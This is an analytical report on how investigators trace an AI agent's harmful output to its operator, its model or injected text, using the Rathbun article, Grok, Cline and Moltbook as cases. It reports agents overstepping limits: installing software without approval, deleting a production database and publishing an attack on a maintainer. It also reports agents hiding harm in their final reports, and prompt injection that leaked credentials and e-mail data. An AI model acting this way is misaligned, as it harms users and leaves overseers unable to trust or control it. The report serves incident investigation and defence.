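# Tracing an AI agent's harmful output to its operator, its model or injected text

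## The three possible sources and what counts as evidence for each

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can send e-mail, edit files, publish posts or spend money as well as answer questions. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it. Agents sometimes do harm, for example by deleting a database or mailing private data to the wrong person. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found 63 publicly reported incidents that met its criteria in all of 2025, and 136 in the first ten months of 2026.

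Investigators have broadly three possible explanations for an agent's harmful output. The operator's instructions may have called for the harmful act. The model may have gone wrong without anyone asking for anything harmful. Or a third party may have planted text that the agent read in a web page, e-mail or document and then followed, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Who has to fix what depends on the source, which also bears on who is liable. The first difficulty in identifying the source is the way software assembles an agent's input.

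### How the context is built

A language model retains nothing between calls, so each time the agent needs another output, the program around the model sends the model the full context, meaning all the material it will work from. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls this program scaffolding. The scaffolding may use a template to join the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request and whatever the tools have returned.

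OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines. Its documentation includes a sample run in which the system prompt is 38,412 characters long, or about 9,600 tokens (the word fragments that models process). SOUL.md, the file where the operator sets out the agent's character and limits, accounts for 912 of those characters, a little over 2 per cent. OpenClaw inserts this file on every turn, along with the memory file MEMORY.md if one exists, without the model having to open them. Another file, TOOLS.md, is too long, so the software cuts it from 54,210 characters to 20,962. An instruction in the operator's files may therefore not have reached the model. Besides the system prompt, the model receives the earlier conversation, command output, attachments, summaries of older exchanges, and hidden wrappers that its provider adds.

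This stream contains labels. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, every message has a role that names its source: OpenAI, the developer of the application, the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier output) or a tool. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. A role doesn't always identify the true source, because the user role is also a catch-all for data and developers may insert "assistant" messages that the model never generated. The whole list of messages then becomes a single sequence of tokens, with short markers where each role begins and ends. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how much those markers differ between model families.

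Models do not reliably go by the markers either. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal states to identify which role a model assigns to each token. In a case study on one open model, text in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct markers, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user markers. The text's style affected the role the model assigned to it more than the markers did. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully reflect the rules it has written for them.

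*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) describes an agent's behavior as $y = F(q, C)$, where the agent $F$ turns the user's query $q$ and the external context $C$ into an action $y$. If $q$ also includes the operator's instructions, the fault lies in $q$ when the operator is the source, in $F$ when the model is, and in $C$ when injected text is. Someone who has only $y$, such as a published post, cannot tell which of these was the source, because many combinations of instruction, model and context can produce the same words.

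### Clean cases and mixtures

Some incidents fit one source well, and Ezell and colleagues cite an example for each source. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok brought up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company attributed this to a change in the system prompt, which is an instruction from the operator. A month earlier an update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected its own changes to training, which would put the fault in the model. In the example of injected text, security testers extracted a Microsoft 365 Copilot user's sensitive data by sending the user an e-mail that contained instructions.

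Even the Copilot case is hard to attribute to injected text alone, since better filtering of incoming text might have stopped the attack. For this reason, Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which can include design choices, circumstances and the agent's own errors.

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) reconstructs twelve minutes of unauthorised activity by an agent in a university lab, a case in which the sources are thoroughly mixed. In its guidelines, the operator told the agent to ask first when uncertain, but also to be resourceful before asking. The agent had already recommended installing a developer tool, and a second, supervising agent had told it to stand down. Six hours later the lead researcher forwarded an online discussion of the same tool, intending only to talk about it, and then said "continué", meaning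 "keep talking". The agent took this as approval. It installed 107 software components, overwrote a registry and then attempted a command that needed administrator rights.

Nobody attacked this system. The forwarded text contained no request, the operator's instructions conflicted, and the model had already shown a tendency towards the act. The installation might not have happened if the text, the conflict or the tendency had been absent. Cuadros and Maiga accept that a single case cannot show which of them mattered.

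Harmful output also commonly results from a combination of injected text and a weak model. Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents offline and tested five current models on them. In the replications where the harmful instruction came from untrusted text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of sessions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 22%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. An operator using either of the first two models could truthfully blame the attacker, but the attacker's text would have failed against a sounder model.

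These mixtures can also develop across sessions, because many agents write notes to a memory store and load them again later. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, point out that the same content can be harmless as temporary context and unsafe once the agent has saved it. A sentence from a web page can be loaded weeks later, labelled as the agent's own note.

### Authorship, instruction and cause

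Suppose an agent mails a firm's client list to a stranger with a covering note. Investigators can ask who wrote the note, who gave the instruction to send the list, and what caused the agent to send it. Much confusion about agent incidents comes from answering one of these questions and presenting the answer as if it settled another.

Authorship concerns only who composed the words. The model may have composed the note or copied it from text that the operator or an attacker supplied, or a human may have typed it. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that people can post through agents' accounts on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. A post there therefore does not establish that an agent wrote it. Even proof that a model composed every word would not show where the instruction came from, because operators shape what Moltbook agents say through files such as SOUL.md without writing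 the posts.

The instruction question is whose wish the agent was carrying out, if anyone's. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) propose tracing each action back through the session transcript and placing it on a scale: directly instructed by the user, derived from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, or indeterminate. The scale has no separate category for planted text, so an investigator would have to add one.

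An action can also have a cause other than an instruction. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. The report on the incident attributed the deletion to the agent's development work and the live site sharing a database. If that is right, the deletion would not have happened had the databases been separate.

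### Cause as a counterfactual

That last phrase contains the definition of cause that this subject needs. A part of the context caused an output if the output would not have occurred without it. Models choose their words partly at random, so the test has to compare rates over repeated runs. Wang and colleagues write it as

$$\tau_M = \Pr[h \mid do(H)] - \Pr[h \mid do(\neg H)]$$

where $M$ is the model, $h$ the harm and $H$ the suspected element. The symbol $do$ means that the experimenter puts the element in or takes it out, and does not merely observe sessions where it happened to be present. Everything else stays the same. For injected text, the control has neutral text of equal length in the same position. In their rebuilt version of the Replit incident, current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of 15 sessions without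 it.

A difference in harm rates does not fully settle whether a passage caused the harm on one past occasion. In an invented example, harm follows in 60 of 100 runs with the passage and in 20 of 100 without it. Of the 60 harmful runs, at most 20 would have been harmful without the passage, so at least 40 needed it. If the re-runs resemble the original, the chance that the passage made the difference in the original run is therefore at least two in three.

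Under this definition, the shares of blame assigned to different causes do not add up to one. Wang and colleagues truncated 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times for each single change to the context. In 118 sessions, at least one change reduced the harm by half or more, and in 62 of those, two or more changes each did so separately. Duplicates, by contrast, can hide a cause. If a planted instruction is both on a web page and in a memory note made from that page, deleting either one may change nothing, so testing them only one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

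Unlike the other two sources, the model can't be removed to see what the agent does without it. Saying that the model caused the harm therefore has to mean that another model in the same position would have acted differently, and the investigator should name that other model. Across all the rebuilt incidents, differences between models accounted for 2% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between incidents accounted for 75%. The models differed most on untrusted instructions, which is also where an investigator most needs to separate the model's part from the attacker's.

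### Weighing a piece of evidence

Investigators often cannot run the counterfactual test and must rely on traces instead. The useful measure of a trace is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the trace is under one explanation than under another. A trace with a ratio near 1 does not help investigators choose between the two explanations, however striking it looks.

In the example of the mailed client list, the probability that a model wrote the covering note might be 98 in 100 if the operator ordered the mailing, and 99 in 100 if the model blundered or followed planted text (these numbers are invented for illustration). The ratio is about 1.01, so even a detector (a tool that judges whether a person or a model wrote a text) that never made errors would barely help investigators choose between these explanations.

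The stranger's address also appears on a page the agent had read shortly before. If planted text caused the mailing, the probability of finding the address there is high, say 90 in 100. If the operator ordered the mailing or the model made a mistake, the address would be there only by coincidence or through some innocent link, say 3 times in 100. The ratio of these probabilities is 30. It would be lower if the page were an ordinary contact list from which the model might have picked the wrong line, and much higher if the page contained an instruction to send client data to that address.

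The ratio then multiplies the prior odds, which are the odds before this evidence came in. If injection and its rivals were equally probable beforehand, a ratio of 30 brings the odds to 30 to 1 in favor of injection. Real base rates for injection are lower. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, 62 had no attacker and 2 were prompt injection. If the prior odds are 2 to 62, the same evidence brings them only to about even.

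The catalogue behind those base rates holds only publicly reported incidents. The pool leaves out agents with malicious owners, so it offers no prior for an operator who meant harm. It also mixes kinds of harm. Data loss was the most common harm in the 72 real cases and disclosure accounted for only 10, whereas 44 of the 76 injection attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products disclosed data. For a leaked client list, 2 to 62 is therefore probably too low a starting point for injection. Investigators may multiply ratios from several findings only if the findings are independent under each explanation. A memory note copied from the planted page is not independent of that page, so the two count as one finding.

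The agent's own account is weak evidence. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent's final message left out or denied the harm, so what such an agent says about its reasons may also be unreliable.

### Where the investigator stands

How many of these findings an investigator can make depends on their access to the system. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through an imagined case in which a financial firm's agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction.

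An outsider has only the outputs, their timing and whatever others choose to hand over. Readers of the article published under the name of an agent called MJ Rathbun began in this position. In one case, the outsider is a regulator, who can show that the harmful behaviour was systematic but cannot tell whether the model or its input caused it. The provider has already updated the model by the time the inquiry starts.

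The firm that operates the agent has prompts, logs, stored documents and records of tool calls. In the imagined case, it finds that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a conclusion of medium confidence. Operators often have less evidence than they suppose, because the exact context is usually lost after the request unless somebody logged it. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw does not store it. OpenClaw's command for inspecting the context shows sizes and the largest contributors, but not the full system prompt.

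The provider holds the model and its training data, so only the provider can trace the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. This is the one high-confidence finding in the case. It also complicates the three-way scheme, because a third party's text introduced a fault into the model during training, before the agent used it. Throughout, Dehghantanha and Homayoun also keep open the hypothesis that a model working as designed produced a harmful output without any attack.

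In practice, access is less complete than these positions suggest, and a provider may hold the weights but never see the operator's documents. The operator and the provider are the best placed to investigate, but both have a stake in the answer. An operator examining its own logs has reason to blame a faulty model or an attacker, and a provider examining its own model has reason to blame the operator's prompt.

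## An investigation from outside: the MJ Rathbun article and the evidence of timing

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a Python programming library, rejected code submitted by an AI agent. Within about two hours, an article attacking him by name appeared on the agent's blog. In a series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh tried to work out who was behind it, using only public records and, eventually, an anonymous statement from the operator. He listed his evidence and put odds on each explanation, so readers can check how much each item contributes.

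### The rejected code and the article

Matplotlib is a library for drawing charts. Its developers work on GitHub, a code-hosting site where anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request, which a maintainer then merges or closes. An account called crabby-rathbun, using the name MJ Rathbun, opened one in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, considered the request clearly AI-generated and thought the crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile pointed to OpenClaw.

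The change replaced one array function with a faster equivalent, and the agent reported that this cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib's policy requires a human in the loop for new code, and Shambaugh had written up this issue as easy practice for beginners. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to accept from anyone.

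The article ran to about 1,100 words and accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping and hypocrisy. The agent linked to it in a comment on the closed request. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a second post from the same day, gives the agent's account of the steps. The agent queried GitHub for Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, found that he had merged a 25% speed-up of his own, wrote the article, uploaded it and posted the link. The account includes mishaps. The system could not find the GitHub command until the agent gave its full path, and the agent had to delete its first comment because its link was wrong. The agent later published an apology, but the article stayed up.

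### Shambaugh's odds

After the operator came forward, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted autonomously, meaning that the operator neither ordered nor approved the article. He gave a 20% chance that the operator had directed the attack, or had seen it happening and approved, and a 5% chance that a human posing as an agent had written the article or prompted a chatbot for it by hand.

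Shambaugh, the person attacked, estimated these odds by judgement, not calculation. They favour the autonomous explanation over the directed one by 75 to 20, which is only a little under 4 to 1. If he had started from even odds, all his evidence would have a combined likelihood ratio below 4. In the invented case of the mailed client list, the stranger's address on a page the agent had read had a ratio of 30 by itself.

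The meaning of Shambaugh's 75% estimate also depends on what counts as "autonomous". In an earlier post, he treated it as human prompting if the SOUL.md file told the agent to retaliate. In the final list, the autonomous explanation covers both an operator who wrote a combative SOUL.md and an agent that made the file combative through its own edits. Shambaugh thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two. His 75% is therefore the chance that nobody specifically ordered this article, and it includes cases where the operator's instructions were combative.

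### Evidence that a machine did the work

The agent's posts are full of what Shambaugh regards as signs of AI writing, such as em-dashes, bold type, headers and short lead-in questions. The operator's post has spelling mistakes and wanders from point to point. This difference makes it unlikely that the operator wrote the article. But a model would have produced the same style whether the agent acted alone, the operator ordered the article, or a human got it from a chatbot and pasted it in. Style is therefore evidence only against a human having written every word, which is one version of the 5% explanation.

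Shambaugh also noticed that the operator's post has curly apostrophes and the agent's posts have straight ones. He inferred that the operator had written the post in a word processor and pasted it in. The agent's apostrophes also appear curly on its website, so the difference must be in the source files. Copying easily destroys such a trace. The copy of Shambaugh's post in the AI Incident Database's *Report 6894* (2026) has straight apostrophes throughout, even in the sentence that describes the contrast. Even if the trace is sound, it only identifies who wrote the operator's statement, and nobody disputed who did.

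The activity record is much better evidence. Shambaugh extracted it from GitHub with a method that a reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown him. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the article appeared eight hours into that period. A person working by hand could hardly have kept that up. The account also published researched posts of around 1,000 words back to back, faster than a human could have produced them. An agent would be expected to leave a record like this, while a human posing as one would be very unlikely to.

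The same record is almost useless for deciding whether the agent acted autonomously or an operator directed it to write the article, because an operator can send a one-sentence order to an agent that has been running for eight hours. Shambaugh took the 59 hours as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. They are good evidence that nobody was typing the agent's commands, but someone could still have asked for the article.

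He also plotted the activity by time of day, but much of it was replies to other people, so the plot seemed to reflect when American users were active more than anything about the agent.

### Evidence on whether the operator gave the order

In the statement, the operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to schedule its own reminders to check for mentions, find projects and open pull requests, and to blog frequently about its work. Most of the operator's messages were very short. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent passed on complaints about the matplotlib affair, the operator told it to "act more professional".

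The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the article before it was published. Shambaugh quotes one sentence of the statement as "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing. An operator who had ordered the attack would probably have denied it too, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1. The statement appeared on the agent's blog, which is good evidence that its writer controlled the agent's accounts. That control would also have let the writer direct the article.

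Even if the statement is entirely true, the operator still played a part, because telling an agent to blog often and to answer people without asking is an instruction, though a vague one. On Gruber and Hilgert's scale, the article might therefore count as derived from an ambiguous instruction rather than initiated by the agent.

Shambaugh counts it in the operator's favour that they came forward at all, but they waited six days, remained anonymous and left the agent running in the meantime. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology, which is conditional on the experiment having "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

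SOUL.md supports the autonomous explanation more strongly than the denial does. OpenClaw's default version already includes instructions to have opinions, to be resourceful before asking, and to update the file as the agent learns who it is. Rathbun's version describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and adds instructions to push back and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. It also contains the rule "Don't be an asshole", so it doesn't read as an order to attack people. Still, an agent with this file might well respond to a rejection by writing an indignant article without further prompting. Only repeated runs with the same file and model could show how often this would happen.

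The operator's copy of SOUL.md matches a copy that the agent posted, except that the agent's copy lacks the last several lines. Shambaugh treats the match as evidence that the file is genuine. But the match adds little support, because both copies came through accounts the operator controlled, and an operator who had invented the file could have supplied both.

It is also unclear who wrote the combative lines. Some of the file reads like AI writing, while "Your a scientific programming God!" reads like a human writing in a hurry. The operator could not say when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", were added or changed. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator assumed that the configuration had drifted after they connected the agent to Moltbook. If so, strangers' posts helped shape the agent's standing instructions, and third-party text is a possible cause,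 though Shambaugh's list does not include it separately.

But both of those lines have features that Shambaugh elsewhere associates with a human. The free-speech line misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", and the "Don't stand down" passage is the only one with curly apostrophes in the file as he printed it. These features are some evidence against drift, but an agent could have copied a misspelled line from something it had read, and models can produce curly apostrophes too.

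The agent's comments about its guidance are of little use. In one that Shambaugh quotes, the agent wrote that it had been told not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers, but only after the matplotlib incident. This agrees with the operator's account, but the agent attributed both the guidance and its own deployment to "MJ (crabby-rathbun)", which is the agent itself. Shambaugh found the comment confused and gave it little weight, and agents' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable anyway. A reader commenting on Shambaugh's post also warned that people had filled the agent's repositories with attempted prompt injections, so by then strangers' text may have influenced whatever the agent wrote.

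Events after the article help slightly in distinguishing between the explanations. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which fits badly with an operator who was trolling. Shambaugh also thinks the article staying online after the apology suggests that no operator was present. That is less convincing, because an operator who had ordered the article would have had good reason to leave it up. Somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within an hour or two of the story spreading, which would suggest a profit motive if the operator was responsible, but Shambaugh thinks opportunists unconnected to the agent more likely created it.

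The operator said they had switched between models from several providers so that no one company had the full picture. This doesn't show whether the operator was careless or malicious, since either might want privacy, but it is a serious obstacle for an investigator. Each provider would hold only part of the record, and an investigator would need to know which model was in use when the agent wrote the article before attempting a re-run. The operator's messages from that night and the edit history of SOUL.md, which Shambaugh had asked to see, could settle the question. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server.

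### Measuring regularity

Timestamps are often public even when an agent's internal records are lost. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use them as a general test of whether humans are steering agents. An OpenClaw agent runs when it receives a message, at scheduled times, and on a periodic wake-up called a heartbeat, which Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* puts at about every 30 minutes. Li took the cycle for Moltbook to be four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent running only on its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and that human prompts, which can come at any moment, make the intervals less regular.

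The measure of rhythm is the coefficient of variation of the gaps between an account's posts:

$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean gap and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gaps. Perfectly even posting gives 0, and a value of 1 means that the gaps typically stray from their mean by as much as the mean itself.

In an invented example, an agent posts every four hours from hour 0 to hour 24. All six gaps are four hours long, so the CoV is 0. If the operator orders one extra post at hour 9, the gaps become 4, 4, 1, 3, 4, 4 and 4 hours, with a mean of 3.43 and a standard deviation of 1.05, and the CoV rises to 0.31. Li classes anything below 0.5 as autonomous, so the account would still be classed as autonomous, even if the post the operator ordered was the harmful one. A measure of an account's posting habits therefore cannot on its own settle the question about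 Rathbun, which concerns a single article.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents from Moltbook's first fourteen days. The calculation uses only posts, because comments often react to what others have just written, the same problem that spoiled Shambaugh's time-of-day plot. Limiting it to accounts with at least five posts left 9,838 accounts, or 17.6% of the total.

| CoV | Accounts | Share | Li's interpretation |
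|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

On this basis Li classified 15.3% of the accounts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Li then traced each of six themes that made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism, to the account that first posted it. None came from a clearly autonomous account, and three came from irregular ones. Li concluded that the famous material was largely human performance.

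All of this depends on irregular timing being a sign of human influence, and Li had no accounts whose true status was known to test this against. Two other signals might have lent some support: content, such as promotional language, phrases reporting a finished task, and strained talk about being an AI, and the profile of the Twitter account that owned each agent. Neither was significantly associated with timing ($p$ = 0.20 for content and 0.42 for ownership). Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

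Li interprets this to mean that the signals capture different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an operator can schedule advertisements at regular intervals. But the same result would also appear if irregular timing had little to do with humans. Li acknowledges that the signals cannot be used to validate one another and relies mainly on an accident as evidence.

### The shutdown as a natural experiment

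After security researchers found Moltbook's database open to anyone, the site went offline for 44 hours, according to Li. By the time it returned, it had reset every agent's login token, so operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reasoned that agents under active human control would come back first. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

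An outage can produce this result without any human prompting. Suppose an agent posts every four hours except during the 44-hour shutdown. With nine ordinary gaps and one of 44 hours, the mean gap is 8 hours, the standard deviation is 12 hours and the CoV is 1.5. Even if the agent kept to this pattern for the entire fortnight, the CoV would be just above 1. Any account that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it has this long gap in its series, while accounts that joined later do not.

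The only filter Li describes removes gaps shorter than one second. If the calculation included the outage as a gap, many of the early returners would have counted as human-influenced simply because they were active before it. Repeating the comparison with the outage removed from every series would show how much of the effect remains.

Li is also inconsistent about which agents returned first. In one place, Li reports that the human-operated agents did. In another, Li reports that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before the human-operated ones, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share reached 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Li counts both patterns as support for the method, but it can't predict both. The 36.9% baseline is also odd, because 54.8% of accounts in the full sample are irregular, and the 87.7% is less striking against that figure.

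Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li's methods section dates it from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours. A start on 1 February, the date in Li's introduction, would give the 44-hour figure. The site also may not have been fully offline for the period assumed in the experiment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports a spike in Moltbook activity around 1 and 2 February, and Li's own data contain 101 comments from a group of four accounts on 2 February.

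### Irregular machines

Zerhoudi and colleagues had a larger collection, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. Of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of that period, 99 had irregular timing, even though they were plainly automated. Their median gaps between actions were under four minutes, and the busiest account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. 26% of all the gaps were shorter than a second. The accounts worked in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, as a program does when it submits a batch of requests and then waits. This mixture of very short and very long gaps produces a high CoV.

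This shows that a high CoV is compatible with complete automation. Li's data contain another example. The same four accounts produced 32.4% of the comments in the initial period, almost all on one day and often within seconds of each other on the same post. Li attributes them to automated scripts, and left comments out of the CoV partly because these accounts would have distorted it. The result from Zerhoudi and colleagues does not directly contradict Li's percentages, because they included comments, classed any CoV of 0.7 or more as irregular, and chose unusually busy accounts.

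An agent can post irregularly without working in bursts, because it may not post at every heartbeat. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes and posts on one waking in ten at random. Its gaps then average five hours, and their CoV is $\sqrt{1-p}$, where $p$ is the chance of posting at each waking. With $p$ = 0.1, the CoV is 0.95, which is at the very top of Li's unclear band even though no human has intervened. A little extra unevenness would push it over 1. The median CoV in Li's sample was 1.08, not far from what such agents would produce.

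*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists ordinary reasons for the extra unevenness. Another user may mention the agent and wake it early, the site may limit its rate of posting, the agent owner's laptop may shut down, or the owner may run out of tokens. Lewis accepts that heartbeat regularity is a meaningful sign of automation across a population, because no human is likely to post exactly on the hour or half-hour, day and night, for a week. Lewis concludes that regular timing can settle whether an account is automated, but irregular timing is only evidence.

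Lewis prefers very short gaps between posts as the sign of a machine. One Moltbook agent, eudaemon_0, posted comments of 704 and 763 characters less than a thousandth of a second apart, which no human could do by typing. Lewis takes such gaps to rule out a human puppeteer, but they show only that software posted the comments. An operator could still have requested them and had a program submit them as a batch. Regular posting has the same limitation, since an operator can write one instruction and schedule it to run every four hours.

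Shambaugh cites Li's study to support the 5% explanation. He describes it as estimating that 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots, though he adds that this might only mean humans prompting their agents. Li's figure of 54.8% is a share of accounts, not of activity, and covers only accounts with at least five posts. It represents 5,387 accounts, under 10% of all the agents in the data. These accounts posted at uneven intervals, which Li took as a sign of human influence of any kind, including an owner who occasionally prompts a real agent. The study contains no estimate of how many humans were posing as agents. Even a sound estimate for Moltbook would be weak evidence here, because Rathbun's account worked through three nights in a row on GitHub.

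## Investigations by people with access to the system

Shambaugh never saw the operator's messages or the context behind the article about him. Investigators in four other incidents from 2025 and 2026 had far more of the records, and they reached four different kinds of answer. Many of them, however, worked for the organisation that could be blamed.

### Grok in May 2025: a changed prompt

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok made off-topic claims about "white genocide" in public replies to users of the social network X. The following night, xAI said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI also said that the change had bypassed its review process and that it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's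 *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

The explanation fits the behaviour, because a bad line in a system prompt can bring up the same topic in conversations on any subject, whereas planted text would have had to reach each conversation separately. A faulty update to the model might have had the same effect as the bad line, and only xAI had the records to rule that out.

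Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, SpaceDaily reported. A model's account of its motives is poor evidence, but its system prompt is part of its input, so its report of such an instruction is some evidence that the instruction exists. The report is no evidence of who approved the instruction, because a model would attribute any system prompt to the company that runs it.

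xAI left that question open by not naming the person who made the change. It promised measures to stop employees modifying the prompt without review, which suggests an insider. If so, the operator's prompt caused the posts, but the intent behind them was one unnamed person's and not the company's. xAI had an obvious interest in that answer. Its owner, Elon Musk, had previously accused South African leaders of openly pushing for the genocide of white people. This does not show that Musk had any part in the change, but it makes it more important to know who made it.

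xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. Two such changes in three months could mean that its controls were weak, or that "unauthorised" was a convenient word. An edit history with account names would help to distinguish these, and xAI published none. It began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub instead, so outsiders can now read what the company says the prompt is. They still cannot confirm what it contained on 14 May, and a published prompt need not be everything the model receives.

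### Grok in July 2025: old instructions and users' posts

Less than two months later Grok repeated antisemitic memes, expressed support for Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts and took the bot offline for a time. By the next day xAI had removed one directive from the prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). The removal shows that xAI suspected the directive by then, but not that it had tested the suspicion.

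On 12 July, xAI gave a fuller account in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It said that an update to code upstream of the bot had reactivated deprecated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update stayed live for 16 hours. To find out which instructions were responsible for the behaviour, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation here means removing part of the instructions and checking whether the behaviour persists.

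Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines that xAI identified. They were instructions for Grok to be blunt and not fear offending the politically correct; to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply; and to answer like a human and keep things engaging.

None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, so the extremist content had to come from somewhere else. Some may have come from users' posts, since a bot told to match the tone of a post will also match a hateful one. xAI said that the old instructions had affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. This did not require prompt injection by users, because the operator had told the model to mirror their posts.

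The model is the other possible source. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models are first trained on unfiltered online data, and he thought the changes had made Grok more likely to reproduce toxic content. xAI stressed that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model. Even if so, the model could still have contributed, and xAI reported no comparison with a different model given the same lines and threads. Because xAI builds the model as well as running the bot, it had reason to accept an explanation limited to the prompt.

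Outsiders could check more of this account than of the one in May. If the 16-hour window is right, the timestamps on X should show the extremist replies beginning late on 7 July and stopping by mid-afternoon on 8 July, although xAI deleted some of the posts. Anyone with access to the same version of the model could also test the three lines on it. They could not repeat xAI's own experiments, because the statement did not include the threads xAI used or how often harmful replies appeared with and without each line.

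### Cline: text in a public issue

Cline is an AI coding tool distributed through npm, a public registry of software packages. Its makers had also set up an AI agent to sort the issues (bug reports and requests) that anyone can post on the project's GitHub page. On 17 February 2026 someone published an unauthorised version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the publisher used a compromised npm token and added an installation script to a package otherwise identical to the previous release. The unauthorised version went up at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, and Cline had released a corrected one by 11:23 a.m.

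Outsiders could tell from the registry's public records that the release was irregular, without relying on Cline's account. StepSecurity compared the records and found that an automated pipeline had published earlier releases, with signed records linking each package to its source code. A user account had published this one manually, without a signed record. The public records did not show how the token had leaked.

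Security researcher Adnan Khan had already explained, in a post of 9 February, that text in an issue could steer the sorting agent, which had access to the project's credentials. About twelve hours after Cline's advisory, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* connected this possible route to the incident. Its author had become suspicious because Cline had rated the incident as low severity.

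*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* describes the same outsiders' search of archived GitHub activity, which found an account called glthub-actions that had opened and closed several test issues on 31 January. The name has an "l" in place of the "i" in "github", which is hard to explain innocently. Whoever opened the issues cannot have learned of the flaw from Khan's post, which he published nine days later. Khan was an obvious person to ask about them. He denies having conducted overt testing on Cline, in an update that the AI Incident Database reproduces, but he had good reason to say so whether or not it was true.

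Neither the GitHub archive nor the npm registry contains the run in which the agent gave up the credentials, which leaves a gap between the test issues and the stolen token. Cline's admissions help to fill it. The company acknowledged that it had not acted on Khan's report until he made it public, and that it had then failed to replace the npm token. This explains how a token exposed before the repair on 9 February could still work eight days later. Cline had nothing to gain by inventing either lapse, so these admissions deserve more weight than its assurance that the release contained no malicious code. Outsiders can also check that assurance by comparing the packages.

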